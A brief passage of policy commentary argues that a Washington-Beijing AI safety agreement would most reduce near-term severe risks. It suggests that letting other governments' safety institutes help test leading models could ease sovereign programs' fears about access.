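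A safety agreement between Washington and Beijing would do the most to reduce severe risks soon, though the 2026 talks have produced little more than a way to stay in touch. It would also confirm the fear behind many sovereign programs that these two governments will decide who gets AI and on what terms. They could ease that fear by letting other governments' safety institutes help test the leading models, which would be a much smaller concession than guaranteeing access.
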